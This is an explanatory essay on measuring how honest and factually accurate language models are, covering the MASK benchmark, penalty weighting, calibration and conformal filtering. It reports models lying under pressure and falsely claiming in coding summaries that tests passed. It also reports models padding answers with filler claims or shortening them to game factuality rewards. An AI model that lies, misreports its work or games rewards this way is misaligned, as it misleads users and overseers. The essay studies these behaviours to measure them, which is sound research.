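Honesty tests compare a model's statements with what it otherwise represents as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, each example concerns one proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie, perhaps a request to write a press statement for an organisation that would prefer a different figure. They also ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no.

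Another model then extracts the answer to the proposition from each response. MASK counts a lie when the model answers consistently without pressure but gives a different answer under pressure. It records separately the cases where the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. On 150 examples labelled by hand, the automatic results agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time.

A model might say the maximum dose of beldoprin is 40 mg when asked plainly, but write 80 mg on a page for the manufacturer's website. MASK would score only the dose and count one lie, whether the rest of the page contained nineteen true statements or none.

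Some MASK prompts involve longer texts. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, one type has the model continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and another tests whether it repeats a falsehood it told earlier. MASK still scores one proposition per example. It also deliberately excludes lies of omission, so it would not count the misleading answer about kidney disease or the mostly true arguments GPT-4o used to promote conspiracy theories.

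In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the MASK examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Newer models can do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a MASK honesty score of 95.4% for that model, the same as the best earlier Claude models.

Scores from different developers may not be comparable. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a coding model an honesty score of about 45%, compared with 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It defines the score as the proportion of honest responses. The original benchmark's main score is the proportion of examples without a lie, so it counts evasions as well as honest responses. A model that evades half the questions and never lies would score 50% under the report's definition and 100% under the benchmark's.

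System cards usually report several other tests besides MASK. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview for factual hallucinations in several languages, hallucinations about its input, and honesty on questions with false premises. According to the digest, the model handled false premises honestly 80% of the time, up from 76% for Opus 4.6. The honesty chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 covers factual hallucinations, MASK, whether the model is biased when it recognises its own work, and answer copying.

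Tests of factual recall often give credit for declining to answer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy on one such test, AA-Omniscience, but fifteenth on a measure of how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining. A model with this profile recalls more facts than its rivals but still guesses when it should abstain. Its guesses could be especially convincing to readers who judge a source by the statements they recognise as true.

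Other honesty tests look at longer outputs. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for use by the Dutch government, includes requests for reports and overviews as well as short answers. A judge decides whether the model explicitly acknowledged its limitations instead of confidently making something up. The judge gives each response a single verdict, so a report with one invented figure can receive the same failing verdict as a report that is invented throughout.

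Anthropic has also tested whether models honestly summarise their own coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. A summary might correctly describe nineteen changes to a program but falsely state that the program passed its tests. Programmers who recognise the nineteen changes may be less likely to run the tests themselves. In the published rate, that summary counts the same as one that is entirely false.

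These honesty scores don't measure how accurate the text around a falsehood was. An experimenter could adapt MASK by asking for the same figure in a one-line reply and in a long product page. That would show whether a model lies more readily when it also has true things to say. The experimenter would still have to show both versions to readers to find out which is more convincing.

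## Whether an error should count for more when its surroundings are accurate

When an answer gives a wrong dose of beldoprin, the true statements around it raise the answer's factual precision and may make the dose more believable. A context weight would counteract this by penalizing an error more heavily when its surroundings are accurate. The case for such a weight depends on how much the surroundings change belief and on how a model would learn to avoid the penalty.

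### Three penalties for one wrong dose

*Equal counting* gives every false claim the same penalty, as FActScore does:

$$\text{penalty} = 1$$

The next two formulas are illustrations, not published methods. *Truth-share weighting* multiplies the importance of the false claim, $w$, by the share of the surrounding claims that are true, $t$:

$$\text{penalty} = w \times t$$

*Belief weighting* multiplies the severity of the error, $L$, by the average belief that readers form in it, $B$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

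$$\text{penalty} = L \times B$$

This is a shortened form of the expected-harm product. It leaves out whether readers act on the claim and whether somebody stops them.

Truth-share weighting takes little extra work, because a fact-checker has already labelled every claim true or false. But it fails in extreme cases. A wrong dose stated alone has no surrounding claims, so if $t$ is set to 0, the error gets no penalty. If all twenty statements in an answer are false, $t$ is 0 for each of them, so the answer gets no penalty either. Replacing $t$ with $1 + \lambda t$ would fix this, but somebody would have to estimate $\lambda$. The formula would still treat one true detail the same as nineteen. It would also count details that readers can't recognise as true, although the effect of surrounding detail on belief depends on what readers find plausible.

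Belief weighting avoids these problems, but it requires measuring or predicting what readers believe. In the earlier calculation based on Szegőfi's model, the patient's belief in the 80 mg dose was 0.50 when the chatbot stated only the dose and 0.94 when it added five true details. If the error has a severity of 10, the penalties are 5.0 and 9.4.

The longer answer should also get credit for its true details. If each is worth $v$ points, the longer answer scores better only if

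$$5v - 9.44 > -5.00$$

which means that $v$ must be greater than about 0.89. (The calculation uses the unrounded belief, 0.944.) A warning that alcohol makes the drowsiness worse might be worth that much to a patient, but the colour of the tablets probably isn't.

That threshold assumes the patient thinks the chatbot either knows everything about the drug or is guessing. The threshold is much lower if she thinks it knows only some of the facts, because the details then raise her belief less.

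| True details | Penalty if the reader assumes all or nothing | Value each detail needs | Penalty if the reader assumes partial knowledge | Value each detail needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | – | 5.0 | – |
| Five | 9.4 | 0.89 | 6.7 | 0.34 |
| Nineteen | 10.0 | 0.26 | 8.6 | 0.19 |

As an answer gets longer, each true detail needs less credit to offset the added penalty, because belief can't rise above 1. Once the patient is nearly certain of the dose, further details add to the credit but hardly at all to the penalty. If every true detail earned 0.3 points, nineteen of them would earn 5.7 and add at most 5.0 to the penalty. Under belief weighting, a chatbot could therefore still raise its score by padding its answer, unless the developer gave no credit for details that don't help the reader.

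### Models that learn to pad

Padding matters in practice because developers also use factuality scores as rewards in training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training a model on factual precision alone raised its precision by 24.7 percentage points, but its answers won only 43.5% of head-to-head comparisons, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

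*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) calls true but irrelevant statements "filler claims". For every training method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler claims. One of the rewards rose with the number of filler claims because its factuality term outweighed its relevance term.

This is the best argument for changing the scores, although a model also makes mistakes in the text it adds as padding. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that the precision of a model's biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. But a model that has learned to pad with easy facts could avoid much of that drop.

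A developer can stop true statements from diluting an error without measuring belief at all. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, did this for document parsers, the programs that turn scanned pages into text and tables. A parser that changes one figure in a financial table can still score very well if the test averages over a long page. Their benchmark therefore calculates two numbers and takes the lower:

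$$S = \min(m, c)$$

Here $m$ measures how much of the page the parser recovered, and $c$ is 1 minus the combined penalties for its errors. The score can't rise above $c$, however much of the page the parser gets right.

Suppose a test of chatbots capped the score of any answer that gave a wrong maximum dose at 0.5. The answers with nineteen and thirty-nine true statements, which scored 0.84 and 0.99 under the combined measure of precision and recall, would then both score 0.5. The wrong dose alone would still score 0, so padding an answer with true statements could raise its score, but only to 0.5.

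A cap sets the same limit whether the surroundings make the error convincing or ridiculous, so it isn't a context weight. If dilution is the only worry, a cap is simpler and needs no experiments on readers. The separate argument for a context weight is that accurate surroundings make the error itself more harmful, which depends entirely on how much more they make readers believe it.

### Severity weights in translation

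Any of these penalties requires a number for how bad an error is. Translation companies have used such numbers for years, often within the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. An annotator marks each error and grades its severity, and each grade carries a fixed number of penalty points.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used point system for translation errors. They fixed a minor error at 1 point and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one. For each value, they resampled their data to see whether the ranking of translation systems stayed the same. A value of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. They gave 25 points to a passage too garbled to annotate and 0.1 to a minor punctuation error. They dropped the "critical" grade because they expected annotators to disagree about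 which errors were critical and which were major.

Freitag and colleagues chose 5 because it suited their purpose, which was to rank systems. It doesn't mean that a major error does five times as much damage as a minor one. *REBEAL* (2026) still uses these points, and counts errors that annotators graded "critical" as major ones. On that scale, a mistranslated drug dose gets a 5-point penalty, the same as any other major error.

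Others have chosen different weights. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, gives default values of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and severe errors. It tells project managers to adapt them, because an error that is critical in one project may be minor in another. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights and kept 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors because they gave the most stable ranking. But the rank correlation was only 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for each of the other sets.

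Weights for factual claims have no firmer basis. Yu and colleagues based their weights of 3, 2 and 1 on research into marking students' work, which recommends using a few whole-number weights. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily from the most important claim to the least, but left them out of their main scores because using them means assuming that every claim matters more than the one ranked below it. They say it is an open question where the weights should come from, and suggest that answering it would mean finding out what users prefer.

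Using a language model to set the weights is risky because its ratings can differ from people's. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared how people and models rated the same kinds of error. People rated colour errors about 20 points below the baseline kind of error. GPT-4o rated them about 2 points above it, though that 2-point difference could be chance.

Dilution also affects how translations are scored. Many companies divide the penalty points by the length of the text, so a longer translation can contain more errors before it fails. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, quote a client who would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation. Dividing by length would let a seven-page sample pass with nearly seven such errors, but the client would fail it at three or four.

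To find out whether others felt the same way, they asked quality managers at three large organisations how many minor errors they would accept in texts of 1 to 20 pages, without doing any calculation. The acceptable number rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Gladkoff and colleagues describe it with the curve

$$E(x) = a \ln(1 + bx)$$

where $x$ is the length of the text and $a$ and $b$ depend on the client. A similar curve would make factual scores stricter on long answers. But three organisations are a small sample, and the managers were judging quality, not danger.

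The difference matters because Gladkoff and colleagues also think that readers feel each mistake less in a long text. If a developer set weights by asking people how bad each error seems, the wrong dose might get a smaller weight in a long answer, where it is easier to overlook and perhaps easier to believe. A context weight has to be based on what readers believe about the claim, which no translation score measures.

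### Ways to game the penalty

A model trained with a context weight might leave out true statements to avoid the larger penalty. By the earlier figures, "The maximum dose is 80 mg" would score higher alone than with five true details worth 0.8 points each, even if one of them was the warning about kidney disease. Models already shorten answers in this way under simpler rewards. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common failure in which a model avoids errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

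The remedy is to give useful details enough credit. If the kidney warning prevents serious illness in some patients, it should be worth far more than 0.89, and the model would score lower if it dropped the warning. The score is then only as good as the developer's estimate of what each detail is worth, which is hard to judge in a test that has to cover medicine, law and cookery.

Under truth-share weighting, a model could also lower its penalty by adding obvious errors. A wrong dose with an importance of 10 gets a penalty of 10 points when all nineteen details around it are true. If the model makes ten of those details false, each with an importance of 0.2, only nine of the nineteen are true and the penalty for the dose drops to 4.7. The ten new errors add about 0.9, for a total of 5.7. The model has nearly halved its penalty by telling ten more falsehoods, which is reason enough to reject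 the formula in this form.

Under belief weighting, the tactic works only if the added errors make readers trust the dose less. Szegőfi's team found no clear sign of this when they placed implausible claims beside the target claim. If blatant errors did make a patient more suspicious, she would also be more likely to ignore the warning about alcohol. A score that credited belief in true claims would include that loss.

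Such credit is needed for another reason too. The dressing-up effect also makes true claims more believable, so a penalty that applies only to errors ignores what the same details do in every correct answer. Take a chatbot that gets the maximum dose right in 95 answers out of 100, and suppose five details raise belief in whatever dose it gives by 0.44. With a severity of 10, the extra penalty for the five wrong answers is

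$$5 \times 0.44 \times 10 = 22$$

If full belief in a correct dose is worth $V$ points, the extra benefit from the other 95 answers is $95 \times 0.44 \times V$, or $41.8V$. The details do more good than harm if $V$ is greater than about 0.53. So persuasive detail could easily be an advantage overall for an accurate chatbot, even though it makes each error more harmful. The balance would be different for a chatbot that often gets doses wrong.

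### Whether importance is enough

The importance of the false claim may account for most of the harm by itself. The maximum dose could easily matter a hundred times as much to a patient as the year of approval. Context makes a much smaller difference. In the worked example, the five details multiply the penalty by 9.4/5.0, or about 1.9, even though the example assumes a reader who is very easily impressed.

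The effect in Szegőfi's betting experiment was smaller. If the bets are taken as a measure of belief, context would multiply the penalty by only about 1.09. Two doctors who rated an error's severity as 8 and 9 would differ by more than that. A developer who now counts all errors equally would gain far more by weighting them by importance than by context.

Weighting errors by importance doesn't distinguish between a terse answer and a detailed one that contain the same wrong dose, though, and a developer choosing between the two styles needs to compare them. Even a small effect from the surrounding detail can add up if millions of people read such answers. These are reasons to measure the effect, but they don't justify adding an unmeasured weight to every score.

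Readers also differ. A pharmacist who knows that the limit is 40 mg might give 80 mg a probability of 0.01 whatever surrounds it, while a new patient reaches 0.94. If nine readers in ten are patients like her, the average penalty at a severity of 10 is

$$10 \times (0.9 \times 0.94 + 0.1 \times 0.01) \approx 8.5$$

For an app that only pharmacists use, it would be 0.1. Developers could set weights for a particular use, as translation managers do. For a general chatbot, an average could hide the people at greatest risk, so publishing separate results for different groups of readers would be better.

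### Honesty and the effect on readers

Counting an error for more when the text around it is accurate fits poorly into tests of honesty, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes or intends, not on how the listener reacts. A model that believes the dose limit is 40 mg and tells a patient it is 80 mg has lied even if the patient doesn't believe it.

Finding out what a model believes is hard enough without adding readers to the calculation. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) separates deception from ordinary error by having another model examine the question, the reasoning and the final answer. It also asks the model for two ratings, one of how likely its answer is to be true, $b$, and one of how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, $c$. The gap between them is

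$$\Gamma = c - b$$

If a model gave its 80 mg answer a 40% chance of being true but rated its ability to defend that answer at 90%, the 50-point gap could be a useful warning about the model. However, *Confidently Deceptive* cautions that such ratings don't establish what a model internally believes. Neither rating depends on whether the answer persuaded a patient.

Other researchers do define deception partly by its effect. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure called *belief misalignment*, which compares the facts with what a listener believes after hearing from a deceiver, for each feature of the situation that the listener cares about. It would detect that true statements had misled the patient with kidney disease, which a count of falsehoods would miss.

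Belief misalignment is the published measure closest to belief weighting, but it uses a language model as the listener. A simulated patient may not respond to the same details as a real one, so developers would need to check the simulation against people before using it to set weights. The measure also can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake without more information about the speaker. It makes sense to use it to measure how misleading an answer is, and to keep that result separate from the model's honesty score.

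### Reporting belief beside accuracy

Developers could publish belief uplift as a separate figure instead of merging it into a score. For the answer with five true details, they would report a factual precision of 5/6, a severity of 10 for the one error, and an uplift of 44 points. A single penalty of 9.4 is less informative, and a penalty of 5.0 is even less so, because it could mean an error of severity 10 that readers half believe or one of severity 5.3 that nearly all readers accept. The developer would want to correct the first error immediately, but the second might need only a clearer warning.

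Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, makes a similar case for severity. The study put 10,000 questions to 21 models whose weights anyone can download, and graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but their errors differed in severity. Wang describes this with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - bm$$

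where $N(m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$. The value of $b$ was 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.12 for Ministral-14B. With each extra point of severity, the number of errors fell by a factor of about 4.5 for the first model and 13 for the second, so serious errors made up more of DeepSeek's total. The error rate alone would not have revealed this.

The severity figures are much less reliable than the error rates. When Wang merged the nine severity grades into five, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.16 with the old one. If a developer had multiplied severity by accuracy, readers couldn't tell how much the result depended on the choice of scale. Doulcet and colleagues acknowledge that their severity grades are expert judgments, not measurements, and they publish the detected errors separately from the penalties so that users can apply their own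 penalties.

Belief uplift would be even less reliable, since nobody has measured it for text written by a model. Publishing it separately would let readers ignore it until better evidence exists. A company that wanted one number for ranking models could still use a severity cap, which requires no assumption about belief.

### A study to estimate the weight

The experiment proposed earlier for the beldoprin answer would test whether accurate details raise belief in a false dose. To decide how much weight to give such an error, researchers would also need to know how the effect changes with the number of details, their accuracy and their relevance. Testing every combination would take dozens of groups. A smaller design starts from one standard answer, in which a chatbot states a false claim with five true details on the same topic, and varies one factor at a time.

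| What varies | Versions to compare with the standard answer |
|---|---|
| Number of details | None, one or nineteen |
| Accuracy | Three true and two false, or all five false |
| Relevance | Details that support the false claim, or details on another topic |
| Source | Another chatbot gives the five details, either all true or all false |

Including the standard answer, there are ten conditions. Each false claim is worded the same way in every condition, and participants get a reference sheet for checking some of the details but not the claim. Each answer should come from a different invented chatbot, because trust in one answer could otherwise carry over to the next.

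Participants would rate the claim's probability from 0 to 100 and then, as Szegőfi recommends, rate the chatbot's reliability. Szegőfi also asks whether true statements from one source would help another source in the same group. The researchers could test this with two chatbots by telling some participants that the same company made both.

Participants would also make a decision, because measuring belief alone wouldn't show whether anybody acts differently. They could plan a day's tablets for an imaginary patient and earn a bonus if the plan was safe and effective. They could also spend part of that bonus to see the official leaflet. The number of tablets they chose would show how they acted, and whether they bought the leaflet would show if accurate surroundings make people less likely to check.

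The number of false claims matters as much as the number of people. Suppose ratings of the same claim have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the true uplift varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of $\tau$. With $J$ claims and $n$ ratings in each condition, the 95% margin of error for the average uplift is roughly

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 30 points and $\tau$ is 10 (both are guesses that a pilot study should replace), 400 ratings per condition give a margin of 9.0 points with six claims, the number in the dressing-up experiments, and 5.2 points with forty. Recruiting more people can't make up for having too few claims, because six claims would leave a margin of 8.0 points even with unlimited ratings.

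Testing whether true details help only when they come from the same chatbot requires a comparison between two differences, which takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect of $d$ standard deviations, the researchers need about

$$n \approx \frac{31.4}{d^2}$$

ratings in each of the four conditions involved. In Szegőfi's data the corresponding effect was about 0.7 points on the six-point scale, or 0.47 standard deviations, which would need about 140. With 400, the study could detect an effect of 0.28.

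Decisions need the largest groups. If people acted on the false claim 64.5% of the time when it stood alone and 70.1% of the time in the standard answer, as in the betting experiment, the researchers would need

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.645 \times 0.355 + 0.701 \times 0.299}{(0.701 - 0.645)^2} \approx 1{,}100$$

decisions in each of those two conditions. The other eight could stay at 400, for a total of 5,400. If each person read four answers, that would take about 1,350 people, and an analysis that allowed for each person's general readiness to believe things. Repeating everything with true central claims, to measure the benefit as well as the harm, would double the number to 2,700.

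The context weight for each condition would then be the average belief in that condition divided by the average belief in the claim alone. If belief rose from 50 to 62 points, the weight would be 1.24, and a margin of error of 5 points on the increase would put it between about 1.14 and 1.34. A developer could multiply the penalty for an error that appears alone by the context weight, but only for readers and subjects like those in the study.

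## Whether calibration methods take surroundings into account

A chatbot could help the beldoprin patient by telling her how sure it is of each statement. If it marked the maximum dose as doubtful, she might check it, however convincing the other nineteen statements were. But developers usually test these confidence figures one claim at a time, so they can be well calibrated even when readers believe an error far too strongly. Linguistic calibration, which scores the beliefs readers form from a whole answer, comes closest to measuring belief uplift.

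### Two scores for stated confidence

Suppose a test covers $N$ atomic claims. Let $c_i$ be the model's confidence in claim $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the two:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If the chatbot assigns 95% confidence to each of the twenty statements about beldoprin, the nineteen true ones each add 0.05² to the sum and the wrong dose adds 0.95². Dividing the sum by twenty gives a score of 0.0475.

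*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the claims into bins of similar confidence. It then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j} \frac{|B_j|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j) \right|$$

Here $|B_j|$ is the number of claims in bin $j$, $\text{acc}(B_j)$ is the share that are true, and $\text{conf}(B_j)$ is their average confidence. The twenty beldoprin claims all fall in one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 95%, so the ECE is 0 even though the patient still can't tell which claim is wrong.

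*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that always states its average accuracy gets a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), but its confidence figures are useless for spotting errors. People run into the same problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores aligned users' trust with a model's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Among answers with similar confidence scores, users couldn't tell right ones from wrong ones.

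The Brier score improves when a model assigns lower confidence to false claims than to true ones. If the chatbot assigned 30% confidence to the dose and 99% to every other claim, its score would improve from 0.0475 to 0.0046.

Neither formula depends on where a claim appears, though, because each uses only the claim's confidence and whether it is true. The two models described earlier have the same factual precision, even though one has all its errors in five wholly false answers and the other has one error in every answer. If they state every claim with 95% confidence, both also have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.0475.

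Some researchers score whole answers instead, comparing a model's average confidence in an answer with the share of its claims that are true. This takes the surroundings into account, but in the wrong direction, because it favours the model whose errors are all embedded among true statements. The model with one mistake per answer gets a perfect Brier score of 0, because each answer is exactly 95% true, matching the model's confidence, while the model with five wholly false answers gets 0.0475.

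### Confidence in each claim

To test calibration claim by claim, a researcher needs a confidence score for each atomic claim. The researcher can ask the model whether the claim is true and use the probability it gives to the word "True", or ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 10.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared these methods on seven open models, all now old. The table gives the ECE for one of them, Qwen2-7B, in percentage points. The last row uses agreement across repeated answers, which the next part explains.

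| Source of the confidence figure | Biographies | Questions on 38 topics | Subjects from real chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the claim alone | 29.3 | 16.1 | 18.7 |
| Model judges the claim in context | 26.5 | 13.9 | 17.2 |
| Model rates its confidence from 0 to 10 | 41.5 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| Agreement across repeated answers | 10.9 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

All these methods did poorly, since a well-calibrated model typically has an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 1 point, though larger models were better at rating their own confidence. The models looked better calibrated when the researchers scored whole answers instead of individual claims, because overconfidence in some claims can cancel out underconfidence in others.

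The first two rows of the table help show whether surroundings affect a model's own judgment. In the second row, the model also saw the passage that contained the claim, or the prompt that had produced it. Across three small models and three sets of questions, this context reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) in eight of nine comparisons. It never made the models worse at giving true claims higher confidence than false ones.

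If accurate surrounding claims usually hid errors from a model, context should have made the model worse at judging whether a claim is true. But context also helps a model work out what a claim refers to, which could outweigh any such harm. The study didn't vary how accurate the surrounding claims were, so its results can't separate the two effects.

### Agreement across repeated answers

A researcher can also put the same question to a model many times and count how often each claim reappears. If $K$ is the set of extra answers and $K_s$ is the set of those that support the claim, then

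$$\text{confidence} = \frac{|K_s|}{|K|}$$

Another version divides by only the answers that support or contradict the claim, leaving out those that don't mention it. Suppose the chatbot answers the beldoprin question ten more times. Six answers give 80 mg, two give another figure and two give none. Three give 2009 as the year regulators approved the drug, and the rest don't mention the year. The simple count gives the dose a confidence of 0.6 and the year 0.3. The other version gives them 0.75 and 1. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, the simple count was better calibrated in all nine comparisons, perhaps because a detail that appears in only a few answers is often invented.

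This method finds errors when the model's answers vary. But if the figure in its training text was wrong, the model may give 80 mg every time. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that agreement can be high when a model is confidently wrong. The patient also asked about the dose, so nearly every answer will state one, while many will leave out the year of approval. An error that the model repeats consistently in the central claim could therefore get the highest confidence in the answer, above true details that it mentions only occasionally.

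The same bias favours vague statements. In biographies, claims like "this person is famous" recur across answers, so they get high confidence, while specific facts about the person's career, which tell the reader more, get less.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared many variants of this method and found that a simple one worked as well as or better than more complex ones. The simple variant tests whether the other complete answers support each claim. Scoring claims also generally worked better than scoring sentences, which may contain several claims.

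*IUQ* (2026) describes a method that uses a claim's neighbours. When one claim is inconsistent with the model's other output, the method also lowers confidence in the claims that follow, by less the further away they are. This makes sense if one fabrication tends to lead to others. But the method adjusts the estimate of whether a claim is true, not of whether a reader will believe it. If a wrong dose appeared among nineteen consistent statements, its neighbours would not lower the confidence assigned to it, though readers may find it most convincing there.

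### Filtering out doubtful claims

A developer can delete claims with low confidence scores instead of showing the scores. *Conformal filtering* sets the cut-off so that a stated share of answers should contain no errors. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces the method to work by Mohri and Hashimoto in 2024. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

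The developer first collects a set of calibration questions, has a model answer them, splits the answers into claims, and labels each claim true or false. A scoring program also rates how well the evidence supports each claim. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim, which is the score of the most convincing false one. With $n$ answers and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the final cut-off is number

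$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

in the list of these cut-offs, sorted from lowest to highest. For 99 answers and a failure rate of 10%, it is the 90th. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above the cut-off, and a model joins the remaining ones into a paragraph. If the new questions resemble the calibration questions,

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

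The guarantee applies to the whole answer, so it is much stronger than 90% factual precision. But up to one answer in ten may contain an error, and a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong year of approval. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so answers about medicines could fail more often if answers about geography fail less. In 2024, Cherian and colleagues extended the method to give guarantees for particular groups of questions.

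An answer counts as wholly true if the filter removes all its claims. Chen and colleagues found that filters with strict targets often left answers empty or too thin to be useful, so they also measured how many answers kept at least one claim. Later versions still use the basic design. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) keeps only claims whose uncertainty falls below a calibrated limit. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) aims for evidence to support every remaining claim in 90% or 95% of answers, so an answer also fails if it keeps a claim that nobody can verify.

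The guarantee can fail when false claims are plausible. Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in test answers with falsehoods written by another model, keeping only falsehoods that the model rated as ones it might have produced itself. The share of answers with no errors after filtering fell well below the target. Adding enough of these falsehoods to the calibration set raised the share again, but the stricter cut-off left many more answers empty.

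### One error left among fifteen true claims

Suppose an answer about beldoprin contains twenty claims, four of them false, including the maximum dose. A filter removes one true claim and every false claim except the maximum dose.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 16 |
| False claims | 4 | 1 |
| Factual precision | 80% | 94% |
| True claims around the wrong dose | 16 | 15 |
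| Other false claims around it | 3 | 0 |

The answer is now much more accurate, but the remaining error, the dose, is surrounded only by true claims. This makes the dose more believable if the three deleted claims sounded wrong, because they would have warned the patient to doubt the rest of the answer. Removing them gives her no new reason to trust the dose if they sounded as plausible as everything else.

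Szegőfi's model gives a rough estimate of the effect. In the earlier calculation, a patient who recognised five true details believed the dose with a probability of 0.944. If she had also seen three other claims that she found as doubtful as the dose, that probability would have been only 0.706. Filtering out those claims would raise it by about 24 percentage points. This is probably an overestimate, because the model assumes that the chatbot knows everything or nothing, and because the experiments found no clear sign that implausible claims reduce belief in a target claim.

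Even then, the filter could easily do more good than harm. If the wrong dose has a severity of 10, the extra belief adds about 2.4 points to its penalty under belief weighting. Ignoring the true claim that was lost, the filtered answer is better if the penalties for the three deleted errors total more than that.

However, a filter removes the claims that its scoring program rates as doubtful, so the errors that get through are the ones it rates as most likely to be true. If people also find these errors believable, filtering leaves fewer errors but more convincing ones.

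Nobody appears to have measured whether people believe a surviving error more after filtering. Chen and colleagues tested the filtered text but not its effect on readers. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains that researchers judge a filtered answer by how many of its claims survive, because they consider detailed answers more helpful. A 2025 study by Do and Geyer, *Hide or Highlight*, cited in *U-Lens* (2026), concerns how the treatment of doubtful content affects users' trust, which is related to belief in a particular false claim but isn't the same thing. A direct test would show people the same wrong dose in the unfiltered and filtered answers and ask how likely the dose is to be right.

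### When only some claims carry a warning

Another option is to keep the doubtful claims and mark them, but readers may then take the unmarked claims as confirmed. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this effect with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*.

In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. The notice reduced the average rating of the marked headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But ratings rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for the unmarked false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for the true ones. These increases were small but statistically significant.

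In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. It used a far more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, on 12 of 16 false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of 16 true headlines.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
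| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. On these figures, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect, because an unstamped headline was then clearly unchecked, but it also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines.

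Participants' explanations fit this account. When only "FALSE" stamps appeared, 38.3% said they thought the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16.0% when both stamps appeared.

Pennycook and colleagues show that this can be a reasonable inference. Suppose the beldoprin patient thinks a claim has probability $p$ of being true, and expects the chatbot to hedge a share $h$ of its false claims and none of its true ones. If the claim carries no hedge, her belief should become

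$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-h)}$$

If she gives the dose a 50% chance of being right and expects the chatbot to hedge three quarters of its errors, the absence of a hedge raises that chance to 80% in her mind. This is justified if the chatbot does hedge three quarters of errors of this kind. But if it hedges only when its repeated answers disagree, it will never hedge an error it always repeats. For those errors, $h$ is 0 and her estimate should have stayed at 50%.

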